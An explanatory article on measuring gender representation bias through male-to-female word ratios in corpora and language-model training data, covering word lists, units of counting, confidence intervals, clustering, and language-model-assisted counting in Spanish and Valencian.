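# Counting male and female references in text: what the ratio shows about bias and about harm

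## What is counted and why

A male-to-female ratio compares how often a text uses words that mark a person as male, such as "he", "man" or "father", with how often it uses words that mark a person as female. Researchers have calculated this ratio for novels, newspapers and encyclopedias, and more recently for the text that companies use to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Male words are usually more common. Many researchers treat this imbalance as a bias in its own right. Some also treat it as a warning that a model built from the text will leave women out of what it writes, or harm them in more serious ways.

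### Corpora and the models built from them

A corpus is a collection of texts used for study or for training a language model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes training corpora for current models that contain several trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, digitized books and computer code. Most developers include some part of the Common Crawl, a series of monthly snapshots of the open web. The crawl overrepresents wikis, news sites and blogs, and it is heavily weighted toward English. Developers then filter the text. One common method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and discards pages whose wording that model predicts poorly. The remaining text tends to resemble Wikipedia's neutral, semi-formal, third-person prose.

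English marks gender in "he" and "she" but not in "I" or "you", so a woman's diary may contain few female words while an encyclopedia article about her contains dozens. A count of gendered words therefore measures whom people write about rather than who writes. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) counted pronouns in 1.8 billion words of fiction from Wattpad, a site where amateurs post stories, and found 1.24 male pronouns for every female one. Women made up 46% of the authors whose gender was known. The ratio was nearly the same for male authors (1.23) and female authors (1.25), so a larger share of women writers would barely have changed it.

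Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, consists of prediction. A training program feeds the model a stretch of the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Suppose that in some corpus the words "the engineer said that" lead on to "he" 80 times and to "she" 20 times. If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the probability 1 − p, its average penalty over those hundred cases is

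−(0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)),

which is smallest at p = 0.8. Training pulls the model toward the frequencies in its corpus. This is the main reason to suspect that a group with few mentions in the training text will get few mentions in the output. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language*, make the argument for gender: if a corpus overrepresents men, models built from it may underrepresent or ignore everyone else.

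The suspicion could be wrong because the 80% and 20% describe what follows one phrase, not the whole corpus. A corpus with four male words for every female one can still have "she" after "the midwife said that" nine times in ten, and a user who asks for stories about midwives will mostly get stories about women. The output also depends on how a program picks words from the probabilities. If it draws at random according to those probabilities, "he" follows the engineer four times in five, but if it always takes the most likely token, "he" follows every time.

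Most people also don't use a base model, which is a model fresh from pretraining. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. This can shift all of these probabilities. Other people write the text for post-training, and a count of the pretraining corpus doesn't include it. One public collection, OpenAssistant Conversations, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* puts the share who identified as male at 89.1%.

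### Representation bias and stereotyping

Representation bias is a gap between how often a text mentions a group and a stated baseline. The baseline might be parity, women's share of the population, or their share of an occupation. Derner and colleagues use the population, where the ratio of men to women is near 1:1. Stereotyping links a gender with particular roles or traits, regardless of how often the text mentions that gender. Researchers often look for it through co-occurrence, which is when two words, such as "nurse" and "she", appear in the same sentence or document.

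Derner and colleagues distinguish representation bias from stereotyping with two short examples. One text mentions men as doctors five times and a woman as a doctor once, which they classify as representation bias without a stereotype. The other mentions five men as doctors and five women as nurses, so men and women appear equally often, but every mention fits the stereotype.

| | Five male doctors, one female doctor | Five male doctors, five female nurses |
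|---|---|---|
| Male-to-female ratio | 5:1 | 1:1 |
| Men who are doctors | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Women who are doctors | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Doctors who are men | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

The bottom row complicates this distinction a little. In the text about six doctors, the men and the women hold the same job, but the pronoun that goes with "doctor" is "he" five times in six. A model in pretraining has to predict that pronoun whenever a sentence about a doctor needs one, so a pure representation gap in a corpus can look like a stereotype in the model's output. Derner and colleagues call the two biases orthogonal, which is right by definition, since either can occur without the other. But they also cite 2024 work by Biesialska and colleagues that reported a relation between the two, so the biases may be less independent in real text.

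Fast and colleagues measured both how often male and female characters appeared in Wattpad stories and how they were described. They counted pronouns, then collected the verbs and adjectives used with characters of each sex and paid workers to sort the 2,000 most common into categories such as "violent", "domestic" and "submissive". Before comparing the sexes, they divided by how often each appeared, because otherwise the surplus of men would have made men seem to do more of everything. Even after this correction, the odds of a word from the "strong" category were about twice as high for male characters as for female ones. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the pronoun ratio of 1.24, and it could have existed even if the ratio had been 1.00.

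### What a count can reach

People worried about gendered words long before language models existed. In the 1989 chapter *Molehill or Mountain?*, the psychologist Nancy Henley argued that well-meaning speakers can "trivialize, ignore, and demean females" merely by following conventional usage. In her view, the problem lies in the common language and requires no ill will, which is why it might appear even in a corpus of documents written without any. Weatherall, in *Sexism in Language and Talk-in-Interaction*, summarizes the early research as a record of how words were used to ignore women, define them narrowly, or demean them.

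These three forms match current terms fairly well. Ignoring women corresponds to representation bias. Defining them narrowly is close to stereotyping. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2015 study by Wagner and colleagues, who found that Wikipedia's biographies of women were more likely than those of men to contain words about family and relationships. Demeaning women matches what Derner and colleagues call semantic bias, language that subtly devalues one gender.

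Counting male and female references can show whether a text leaves women out, but not how it portrays them. A biography that focuses on a scientist's marriage adds as many female words as one that focuses on her experiments, and perhaps more. In a corpus where male words outnumber female ones, an office memo that calls grown women "girls" moves the ratio toward parity, and adding enough insults to women could bring it to 1:1.

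Counts can only partly show whether a text ignores women. Many languages have a generic masculine, a form that speakers use for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender, such as Spanish "los profesores" for teachers of both sexes or the older English "he" for anyone. *Feminist Philosophy of Language* describes philosophers' complaint that such terms obscure women's importance and distract attention from their existence. This complaint is about what readers think of when they meet the word, which is a question for psychologists and can't be settled by counting how often "he" appears.

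### Two kinds of harm

Researchers who study the social effects of AI distinguish representational from allocational harm. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, or from leaving the group out. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines allocational harm as an inequitable distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans and jobs. The same paper holds that representational harm often contributes to allocational harm and can also do damage by itself. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that harm to what people come to aspire to is a further category, distinct from both.

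Allocational harm is easy to recognize in principle, because a person either got a loan or did not. Recognizing representational harm depends largely on the definition. Derner and colleagues write that representation bias in a corpus itself "constitutes a form of representational harm". By that definition, a lopsided ratio is itself a harm, so no further evidence of harm is needed.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system's output does from the harm that follows. They borrow the distinction from the philosophy of language, which separates what an utterance does, such as making a request, from its effects, such as somebody passing the salt. They class stereotyping, demeaning and erasure (the failure to recognize that a group exists) as things an output does. The harm that follows is above all the further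 entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. They place that entrenchment at the moment of output, before anyone has changed a belief or lost a job, so part of the harm still follows from their definition and not from observation. But harm in their sense requires an output, so a corpus that nobody has used to build anything has not yet harmed anyone.

Erasure is the harm closest to what a low count seems to show, and the hardest to identify. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that erasure can only be inferred from something observable. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The paper defines erasure as the de-emphasis of a target compared with an alternative that does less to reproduce social or historical patterns one has reason to reject. A claim of erasure must also specify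 what knowledge the text was supposed to reflect.

If nine men and one woman speak at a meeting and the summary mentions all ten, the ratio of men to women in the summary is 9:1, even though nobody has been left out. If five men and five women speak and the summary omits only one woman, the ratio is a mild 5:4, but there is a case for erasure. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, then, a low count of women is evidence of erasure only once someone has said what the text should have contained and why.

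### From words to harm

Anyone who takes a male-to-female ratio as a sign of harm is using it as a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The ratio has to stand in for a good deal, and the reasoning runs along a chain of four links:

1. the words in the corpus, meaning how many male and female gendered words it contains;
2. the people in the corpus, meaning how many men and women those words refer to, and in what roles;
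3. the model's output, meaning whom the model writes about and how;
4. the effects on people, whether on what they believe and feel or on the jobs, loans and other goods they receive.

A count measures only words, which are an unreliable guide to how many people a text mentions. A novel may call one sea captain "he" three hundred times in a chapter. The ratio also depends on what is counted. The Wattpad stories had 1.24 male pronouns for every female one, but from the same stories Fast and colleagues also extracted 25 million actions by male characters and 17 million by female characters, a ratio of about 1.5, and 2.3 million adjectives for males and 2 million for females, a ratio of about 1.15.

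The link between the people mentioned in a corpus and a model's output depends on pretraining pulling the output toward the frequencies in the text. Prompts, the method of picking words and post-training can all weaken or strengthen that pull. The link between the output and its effects depends on what readers, employers and lenders do with the text, and few studies measure this directly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* reported in 2022 that researchers rarely benchmarked real-world disparities resulting from model-written text. It proposed measuring differences in a model's performance between groups instead, because such tests are easier to build and one might expect the differences to lead to harm later. Counting words in a corpus relies on a similar expectation, but the counts are further removed from the outcome.

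Harm can also arise outside this chain. A newspaper's choice of whom to write about may affect its readers with no language model involved. A model that ranks job applications can treat women unfairly without writing any gendered words.

Derner and colleagues call the detection of representation bias in raw corpora a critical first step toward reducing bias. Whether it is depends on how well counts of gendered words reflect references to people, whether training text affects model output, and whether the text or the output affects people. Researchers can test the first link by labeling sentences by hand and comparing the labels with an automatic count. For the second, they can compare training text with model output to see whether the two vary together, and change the gendered words in the training text to see whether the output changes as a result. To test the third, they need to study what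 happens to people, such as what readers infer from a text or who gets an interview after a model has sorted the applications.

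## Counting gendered words in English text

To count gendered words, a researcher chooses a list of male and female words and writes a program that splits the text into words and looks each one up. The program counts the matches for each gender and divides the male total by the female total. This takes little enough computation to do for billions of words, and anyone who repeats it with the same list and text should get nearly the same figure. But the result can change a good deal with the choice of list, the unit of counting and the amount of text in the sample.

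### From a word list to a ratio

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, used a list of nine male and nine female words:

| Gender | Words |
|---|---|
| Male | he, him, his, himself, he's, man, men, boy, boys |
| Female | she, her, hers, herself, she's, woman, women, girl, girls |

BOLD is a collection of 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, which researchers use to test whether language models continue them in biased ways. Dhamala and colleagues used the list of gendered words to label short passages. They counted a passage as male if it had more male words than female ones, and as neutral if it had neither. They called this "unigram matching" (a unigram is a single word). Derner and colleagues later used the same list to calculate ratios for samples from whole corpora.

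The program has to match whole words, because "he" also occurs inside "the" and "man" inside "woman". Contractions are a minor problem because the list includes "he's" but not "he'll" or "he'd". Some programs split "he'll" and count the "he", while others keep it whole and don't count it. The same happens with "she'll", so this affects the totals more than the ratio.

Here is a short invented passage to try the list on:

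> Maria Lopez reached the island in March. The harbormaster gave her his own chart, because he doubted that she could find the channel. Lopez thanked him and sailed on. No man can learn that coast from a book, Lopez wrote later to her mother.

The male matches are "his", "he", "him" and "man". The female matches are "her", "she" and "her". The ratio is 4:3, or about 1.33:1. The passage is male under BOLD's labeling rule, even though it mentions two women and one man.

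Several things went wrong. "Man" in the last sentence means anybody, but it counts as a male word. The passage names Lopez three times, and the list contains no names. "Mother" isn't on the list either. Someone who read the passage and counted every reference to a particular person would find four to the harbormaster and seven to Lopez and her mother. Adding "mother" and "father" to the list would change the ratio to 4:4. (Singular "they" would add to neither total.)

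In a large corpus such misses matter only if they fall more heavily on one gender. Suppose a text contains M references to men and F references to women, and the list catches a fraction a of the male references and a fraction b of the female ones. Leaving false matches aside, the count gives

measured ratio = (M / F) × (a / b).

If a word list catches the same share of references to men and to women, such as a third of each, the male-to-female ratio comes out right. If it catches half the references to men and a third of those to women, the ratio comes out 50% too high.

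Dhamala and colleagues tested the list against human judgment. At least three crowd workers labeled each of 1,020 passages about occupations as male, female or neutral. When the list labeled a passage as male or female, the workers agreed at least 96% of the time, but the list found only 82% to 83% of the passages that the workers considered gendered. The rates for male and female passages differed by less than two percentage points, too little to change a ratio much. The researchers anonymized the passages before showing them to the workers, so the test reveals little about how well the list handles references to people like Maria Lopez, whom a text may identify mainly by name. The test also scored whole passages, so a passage with six female references counts as a success even if the list catches only one of them.

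### Words, shares and documents

Besides the ratio, researchers report these counts in two other ways. The first is as a share of all words, which is each total divided by the number of words in the text. In the invented 44-word passage, male words make up 9.1% of the text and female words 6.8%. The second is as a share of documents, which is the percentage of documents that contain at least one male word and the percentage that contain at least one female word.

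Dividing the male share of all words by the female share gives the same ratio, because the length of the text cancels out. The shares also show how common gendered words are, which the ratio does not. A ratio of 4:3 could come from seven gendered words in a paragraph or seven in a library. Counting documents instead of words can give a different answer. For example, a corpus might contain one 400-word football report with 40 male words and no female ones, and nine 100-word notices whose only gendered word is a single "she". Male words outnumber female words 40 to 9, but nine documents contain a female word and only one contains a male word.

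| Unit | Male | Female | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 40 | 9 | 4.4:1 |
| Share of all 1,300 words | 3.1% | 0.7% | 4.4:1 |
| Documents with at least one | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.11:1 |

Both answers are correct. A model in pretraining has to predict each of those words, so the word count better measures how much practice it gets with "he" and "she". The document count is better for finding how many texts mention a woman at all.

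Meta counted how many documents contained each pronoun in the English pretraining data for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. About 75% of the documents contained some form of "he", "she" or "they". Of those, 50.73% contained a "he" form and 28.45% contained a "she" form, or about 1.8 documents with "he" for each one with "she". Many documents contain both, and a document with a single "he" counts the same as one with three hundred. So "he" appears in more documents than "she", but the ratio of male to female words in the corpus could be higher or lower than 1.8:1.

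### How the list changes the result

Meta also searched the same data for words that describe people's identity. Among the documents with at least one term for gender or sex, 50.0% contained "female" and 39.1% contained "male", or about 0.8 documents with "male" for each one with "female". The corpus and unit were the same as for the pronouns, but with a different word list, the female word was ahead.

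Meta suggested that the difference might reflect what linguists call markedness, the habit of spelling out whatever departs from the assumed case. A writer who thinks of engineers as men will write "an engineer" for a man and "a female engineer" for a woman. If this explanation is right, the surplus of "female" comes from treating men as the default, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign that women were well represented. Meta didn't test the explanation, and "female" has other uses, such as describing animals. The identity terms are also much rarer than the pronouns. Only 5.91% of documents contained any of the terms for gender or sex, so "female" appeared in about 3% of all documents, while "she" forms appeared in about 21%. A count that combined the two kinds of words would mostly reflect the pronouns.

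*The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) counts nouns instead of pronouns because it was designed to work in 55 languages. Some of these, such as Finnish and Turkish, have no separate words for "he" and "she", but nearly all have words for "mother" and "father". The researchers started with about ten English nouns for each of three classes: masculine ("man", "dad"), feminine ("woman", "mom") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated the nouns and sorted the translations into classes again, since a noun may change class between languages, as some do in Spanish. The program counts the nouns from each class, so "my mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine total, and then divides each total by the number of words in the text.

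For English, they ran the program on a sample of Common Crawl and on two sets of sentences that researchers use to test translation systems:

| English text | Words | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 2,529,756 | 0.120% | 0.115% | 0.96:1 |
| NTREX (news) | 48,254 | 0.166% | 0.203% | 1.22:1 |
| FLORES (based on Wikipedia) | 23,211 | 0.121% | 0.065% | 0.54:1 |

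The two genders are almost level in the web pages, with women slightly ahead. Comparing this result with the 1.8:1 ratio for Llama 2's data can't isolate the effect of counting nouns instead of pronouns, because the two counts also use different texts and units. The nouns also cover only a narrow part of what people write. Fewer than one in ten English documents in the Common Crawl sample contained any noun on the list, even with the unspecified ones included. Family words make up much of the list, so the result depends heavily on how often people write about their relatives. A web page about a prime minister may contain "he" fifty times and no word from the list.

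Dhamala and colleagues used word embeddings to try to catch gendered words that a fixed list misses. An embedding represents a word as a row of numbers, which a program learns from text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. The researchers calculated how closely each word lined up with the direction from "he" to "she". In one version, they labeled a passage by its most gendered word if that word's score passed a threshold. On 1,699 Wikipedia sentences about industrial and manufacturing jobs, the word list gave 23 male and 17 female sentences, a ratio of 1.35:1. The embedding method gave 29 male and 36 female sentences, or 0.8:1. On sentences about science and technology, both methods gave far more male sentences than female ones, at 9:1 with the list and 6.6:1 with the embeddings.

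The widest disagreements come from dictionaries of words that people associate with a gender but that don't mark anyone as male or female, such as "tough" and "cute". *Transcending the "Male Code"* (Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre, 2023) applied two of these dictionaries to ReDial, a dataset of 1.37 million words in which pairs of people recommend films to each other. Roberts and Utych built one dictionary in 2019 to study political language by asking 175 crowd workers to rate words from feminine to masculine. It has a loose version and a strict one that keeps only the most strongly gendered words. Gaucher and colleagues built the other in 2011 to study job advertisements.

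| Dictionary | Masculine matches | Feminine matches | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Utych, loose | 1,696 | 10,724 | 13.7% |
| Roberts and Utych, strict | 989 | 831 | 54.3% |
| Gaucher and colleagues | 91 | 4,237 | 2.1% |

The same conversations are overwhelmingly feminine, slightly masculine or almost entirely feminine, depending on how the words are counted. Two words account for most of this. "Love" produced 6,462 of the feminine matches in the loose dictionary, nearly all from people saying that they love a certain kind of film. "Kind" produced 3,801 of the 4,237 feminine matches in the job-advertisement dictionary. Gaucher and colleagues meant "kind" as a description of a person, but the film fans used it to ask what kind of movie the other person liked.

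Seaborn and colleagues then removed 44 ambiguous words and counted again with the two dictionaries combined. ReDial now had 1,344 masculine and 1,128 feminine matches. MASSIVE, a dataset of commands to a voice assistant, had 54 masculine and 12 feminine matches, which they took as evidence of a masculine bias. But 25 of the 54 masculine matches were the word "dog". The researchers also chose which words to remove after seeing results they rightly distrusted, and a correction made at that stage leaves a lot to judgment.

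Lists of words that do mark gender were more reliable. In ReDial, Seaborn and colleagues counted pronouns and then applied two separate lists of gendered nouns and similar words. The male-to-female ratios were 2.5:1, 2.1:1 and 2.2:1. In MASSIVE, where gendered words were scarce, they counted 71 male pronouns and 50 female ones. One word list matched 185 male words and 243 female, while the other matched about 250 male and 200 female. "Mom" accounted for 63 of the 243 female matches, probably because people ask their devices to call or message their mothers. It seems that most sensible lists will detect when a text mentions one gender twice as often as the other, but when the difference is small, the choice of list can determine which gender appears more common.

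### How many matches a ratio needs

A small difference can also come from chance if the researcher counted only a sample. Derner and colleagues took their English text from four collections of paired English and Spanish sentences. Europarl contains proceedings of the European Parliament, CCAligned contains web pages from Common Crawl, Global Voices contains news stories by an international network of writers, and WMT-News contains news articles for testing translation systems. They drew two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each collection and applied the list from BOLD to the English half.

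A thousand sentences sounds like plenty, but most English sentences contain no word from the list. One CCAligned sample produced 31 matches in total. To see how much chance could matter, it helps to turn the ratio into a male share, p, which is the number of male matches divided by all n matches. If the matches were independent of one another, like draws from an urn, the standard error of that share would be

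√(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% interval would run from about 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share for the whole collection in about 95 samples out of 100. In the first Europarl sample there were 32 male and 23 female matches, so p is 32/55, or 58%. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 45% to 71%. Here is the same calculation for all eight samples:

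| Sample | Male | Female | Ratio | Male share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl 1 | 32 | 23 | 1.39:1 | 58% | 45–71% |
| Europarl 2 | 38 | 26 | 1.46:1 | 59% | 47–71% |
| CCAligned 1 | 16 | 15 | 1.07:1 | 52% | 34–69% |
| CCAligned 2 | 15 | 14 | 1.07:1 | 52% | 34–70% |
| Global Voices 1 | 136 | 95 | 1.43:1 | 59% | 53–65% |
| Global Voices 2 | 129 | 90 | 1.43:1 | 59% | 52–65% |
| WMT-News 1 | 200 | 65 | 3.08:1 | 75% | 70–81% |
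| WMT-News 2 | 248 | 72 | 3.44:1 | 78% | 73–82% |

Derner and colleagues write that all of these datasets lean toward male references. The counts support this for WMT-News but not for CCAligned, where the intervals run from about one male word for every two female words to more than two male words for every female word. A single extra sentence about a woman could have reversed the lean in either CCAligned sample. Europarl has nearly the same ratio as Global Voices but only a quarter of the matches, so its intervals include parity. Even when the two Europarl samples are combined, for 70 male and 49 female matches, the interval for the male share runs from 50% to 68%.

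Derner and colleagues take the similar ratios in the two samples from each dataset as a sign that the samples are reasonably representative. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two samples of about 30 matches would typically differ by around ten percentage points in their male share by chance alone. The two CCAligned samples differ by a tenth of a point mostly through luck, and their closeness doesn't make either estimate more precise than its 30 matches allow.

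They chose 1,000 sentences, following standard sampling guidelines, to balance cost and representativeness. A sample of that size can estimate a proportion of sentences, such as how many mention a person, with a margin of error of at most about three percentage points. The male-to-female ratio, however, depends only on the sentences with a match, and estimating the male share to within three points requires about 1,070 matches. At the match rate in the first CCAligned sample, finding that many would take roughly 34,000 sentences. In WMT-News, which mentions people more often, it would take about 4,000.

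The noun counts in Muller and colleagues have the same problem. Their percentages for the Wikipedia-based sentences correspond to about 28 feminine and 15 masculine nouns, which gives an interval for the male share of 21% to 49%. For news, the counts are about 80 and 98, and the interval is 48% to 62%. Muller and colleagues nonetheless list English among the languages in which the news sentences lean male. They report a lean when the gap between the two shares exceeds twice its standard error. They give the English gap as 0.037 and the standard error as 0.0003, but the gap appears to be in percent and the error in fractions. In the same unit, the error is about 0.028, and the gap is less than twice the error. Only the Common Crawl sample, with nearly 6,000 matches, is large enough to give a narrow interval, from 48% to 50%.

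### Why the intervals are too narrow

All of these intervals assume that each match is independent of the others, but gendered words aren't. The three male words in "He said he had left his coat" all refer to one man. Once a writer has introduced a woman, the next gendered word is likely to be "she" or "her". Three hundred matches may therefore carry no more information about the corpus than a hundred independent ones.

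If every match were paired with another of the same gender, the number of independent observations would halve, and the intervals would widen by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41%. The interval for the first Europarl sample would then run from 40% to 77%. The interval for the first Global Voices sample, which had looked clearly male, would run from 50% to 68%. The first WMT-News sample would still lean clearly male, at 68% to 83%. Nobody has published how strongly the matches in these samples cluster, so the true widening could be smaller or larger.

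Derner and colleagues sampled individual sentences, which reduces clustering. In a collection of millions, two random sentences will rarely come from the same document, so most of the remaining clustering is within sentences. WMT-News is the exception because it has only 14,522 sentence pairs, so a sample of 1,000 takes about one in fifteen. An article of thirty sentences would supply two of them on average, quite possibly about the same politician.

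The assumption of independence fails much more for some words than for others. Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, compared "for" and "I" in the British National Corpus, a collection of almost 100 million words. Each occurs about 870,000 times, but "for" is spread fairly evenly, while "I" comes in bursts separated by long gaps. On their scale, where 1 means that a word occurs at random and lower values mean more bunching, "for" scored 0.93 and "I" scored 0.57. They didn't report scores for "he" and "she", but these probably bunch too, since both depend on whom a text is about.

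Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an extreme case. In the fiction section of the same corpus, the name "Matilda" appears 577 times, and male authors use it almost three times as often per million words as female authors do. A standard test that treats every word as independent puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance below one in 10,000. But the name occurs in only 5 of the 409 texts, and a single book by a man contains 408 of the uses. A test that treats each text as one observation puts the probability above three in four. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, rejects the classical tests for corpora altogether, arguing that the randomness they assume is missing. According to Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, researchers who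 look for words unusually common in one corpus routinely ignore how unevenly words are spread across texts.

One remedy is to resample whole texts, a method called bootstrapping. The researcher draws documents at random from the corpus, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set has as many documents as the original. The program calculates the male-to-female ratio for this set and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If a few long biographies supply most of the female words, some sets will include them twice and others will leave them out, so the ratios will vary widely and produce a wide interval.

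For English, an even simpler option is to count gendered words in every sentence. Matching eighteen words takes almost no computation, so a program could search all 15.25 million English sentences in CCAligned instead of 1,000. That would remove the sampling error from any statement about CCAligned itself. To conclude that news in general mentions men more than web pages do, researchers would still have to treat the documents as a sample, because another year's news would be about other people.

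## Counting references to people in languages with grammatical gender

In English, "mother" is a female word because of its meaning, and "table" has no gender. In Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, even nouns for objects, such as "mesa" (table, feminine) and "libro" (book, masculine). Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009) distinguish three uses of the masculine in languages like this. It can be an arbitrary category, as it is for books, refer specifically to males, or refer generically to both men and women. Anyone who wants to count references to men has to pick out the specifically male uses, which are hard to identify from the grammar alone.

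### Why a translated word list fails

The English word list from BOLD doesn't work when translated into Spanish. "Her" can become "la", but "la" is also the word for "the" before a feminine noun, so a program would count "la mesa" ("the table") as a female reference. "His" and "her" can both become "su", which doesn't mark the owner's gender. "He said" and "she said" are both usually "dijo", because Spanish speakers tend to leave out subject pronouns.

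Spanish also marks gender in many places where English doesn't. A friend is an "amigo" or an "amiga", and a teacher is a "profesor" or a "profesora", so a list would need thousands of nouns to catch most references to people. Doyen and Todirascu (2025) gathered 16,652 such nouns for French in *Man Made Language Models?*. Many of them can also refer to things other than people. "Facteur" means a mailman or a factor, and "navigateur" means a sailor or a web browser, so Doyen and Todirascu had a language model check whether each match referred to a person in its context.

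Counting every masculine and feminine noun requires no list, but most of the nouns counted don't refer to people. In a sample of 1,000 Spanish sentences from Europarl, Derner and colleagues found 3,531 masculine and 3,131 feminine nouns and pronouns, a masculine-to-feminine ratio of 1.13:1. About one in ten of these words referred to a person, and among those the ratio was 3.98:1.

### A language model as the counter

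Derner and colleagues gave the job to gpt-4-turbo, a language model from OpenAI. It works through a corpus one sentence at a time, in three steps:

1. find every noun and pronoun;
2. mark whether each one refers to a person (P) or not (N);
3. record its grammatical gender, masculine (M) or feminine (F).

The male-to-female ratio is the number of words marked P and M divided by the number marked P and F. Older software can find nouns and look up their gender, but whether a noun refers to a person depends on its meaning in the sentence. The model's prompt contains five Spanish sentences with the correct answers, followed by the sentence to analyze. It also includes an instruction to leave out surnames, which don't show gender in Spanish. The method ignores articles and adjectives because they take their gender from the noun. Otherwise "las profesoras cansadas" (the tired teachers) would count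 three times.

One of the five sentences begins "Mi colega Sr. Allan Hofmann se dirigió a los ciudadanos de Madrid" (my colleague Mr. Allan Hofmann addressed the citizens of Madrid). It ends with him reminding them "que son personas con derechos y responsabilidades" (that they are people with rights and responsibilities). This is the answer that the researchers give the model:

| Word | Meaning | Person? | Gender | Adds to |
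|---|---|---|---|---|
| colega | colleague | P | M | male |
| Sr. | Mr. | P | M | male |
| Allan | first name | P | M | male |
| ciudadanos | citizens | P | M | male |
| Madrid | city | N | M | neither |
| personas | people | P | F | female |
| derechos | rights | N | M | neither |
| responsabilidades | responsibilities | N | F | neither |

The ratio of male to female words in this sentence is 4:1. Three of the four male words refer to Hofmann. The fourth, "ciudadanos", and the one female word, "personas", both refer to the citizens of Madrid, presumably about half of whom are women. The English translation contains no word from the BOLD list, so its count would be 0 to 0.

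The model can also detect women whom an English count would miss. In another of the five sentences, the writer describes feeling like a "ciudadana del mundo", a citizen of the world. The feminine ending shows that the writer is a woman, which the English "citizen" does not.

### What the validation measured

To test the method, Derner and colleagues labeled the nouns and pronouns by hand in 100 Spanish sentences from Europarl and in 100 sentences of Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken around Valencia. They then ran the model five times on each set. Suppose the model gets both labels right for c words and at least one label wrong for i words, misses m words, and returns e extra words that aren't in the hand-labeled set. The researchers calculated

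precision = c / (c + i + e) and recall = c / (c + m),

and combined them into an F-score,

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F-score for gpt-4-turbo was 90.24% for Spanish and 84.43% for Valencian. The four other models tested on the Spanish sentences scored between 77.58% and 87.04%. These scores use a formula for recall that leaves out words the model found but mislabeled. The more usual formula counts those words as failures and would lower gpt-4-turbo's scores to about 89.5% for Spanish and 82.8% for Valencian.

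These are good scores for a hard task, but they cover all nouns and pronouns, most of which refer to things. Judging by the larger Europarl samples, 100 sentences contain about 660 nouns and pronouns. About 70 of them refer to people, and only about 14 of those 70 are feminine. A model that labeled every word for a thing correctly and every word for a person incorrectly would still score about 89%, and gpt-4-turbo scored 89.4%. Its errors almost certainly didn't follow this pattern, but the published scores can't show how many of them were on words for people.

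Even an F-score for person words alone wouldn't give the error in the ratio. Suppose a corpus really contains 400 masculine and 100 feminine words for people:

| Mistakes by the model | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 4:1 | 100% |
| Labels 5% of masculine words feminine | 380 | 120 | 3.2:1 | 98.0% |
| Gives 5% of both the wrong gender | 385 | 115 | 3.3:1 | 97.4% |
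| Misses 10% of both | 360 | 90 | 4:1 | 94.7% |

The model with the lowest F-score gets the ratio exactly right. If a model mislabels masculine and feminine words at the same rate, the ratio moves toward parity, because there are more masculine words to get wrong. With such errors, the true ratios in Spanish would be higher than the published ones. To correct for them, researchers would need to know how often the model mislabels words for people in each gender. Because 100 sentences contain only about 14 feminine words for people, they would have to label many more sentences by hand.

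### The same sentences in two languages

Derner and colleagues counted the English half of the sentence pairs with the BOLD list, then applied the method to the Spanish half. The table combines the two samples from each collection.

| Collection | Spanish male words | Spanish female words | Spanish ratio | English ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 1,128 | 285 | 3.96:1 | 1.43:1 |
| CCAligned | 500 | 117 | 4.27:1 | 1.07:1 |
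| Global Voices | 1,699 | 383 | 4.44:1 | 1.43:1 |
| WMT-News | 1,637 | 293 | 5.59:1 | 3.27:1 |

The individual Spanish samples ranged from 3.94:1 to 6.04:1. In Valencian, six samples of official documents ranged from 2.03:1 to 2.88:1. The researchers suggest that official writing may follow more formal and inclusive conventions. Formality alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Spanish proceedings of the European Parliament are also formal and have a ratio of about 4:1. The model's lower accuracy in Valencian may also have moved the ratio closer to 1:1. But the model would have had to give about 16% of the words for people the wrong gender to turn 4:1 into the combined Valencian ratio of 2.4:1.

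Comparing paired sentences holds the subject matter fixed. In the first CCAligned sample, the English sentences contain 16 male words and 15 female ones, while their Spanish counterparts contain 246 and 61. The English count is small, but chance doesn't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the male share in Spanish (76% to 85%) lies entirely above the English one. If the translations are faithful, both versions refer to the same men and women, so the difference between male-to-female ratios of about 1:1 and 4:1 must come from the languages and from how the researchers counted.

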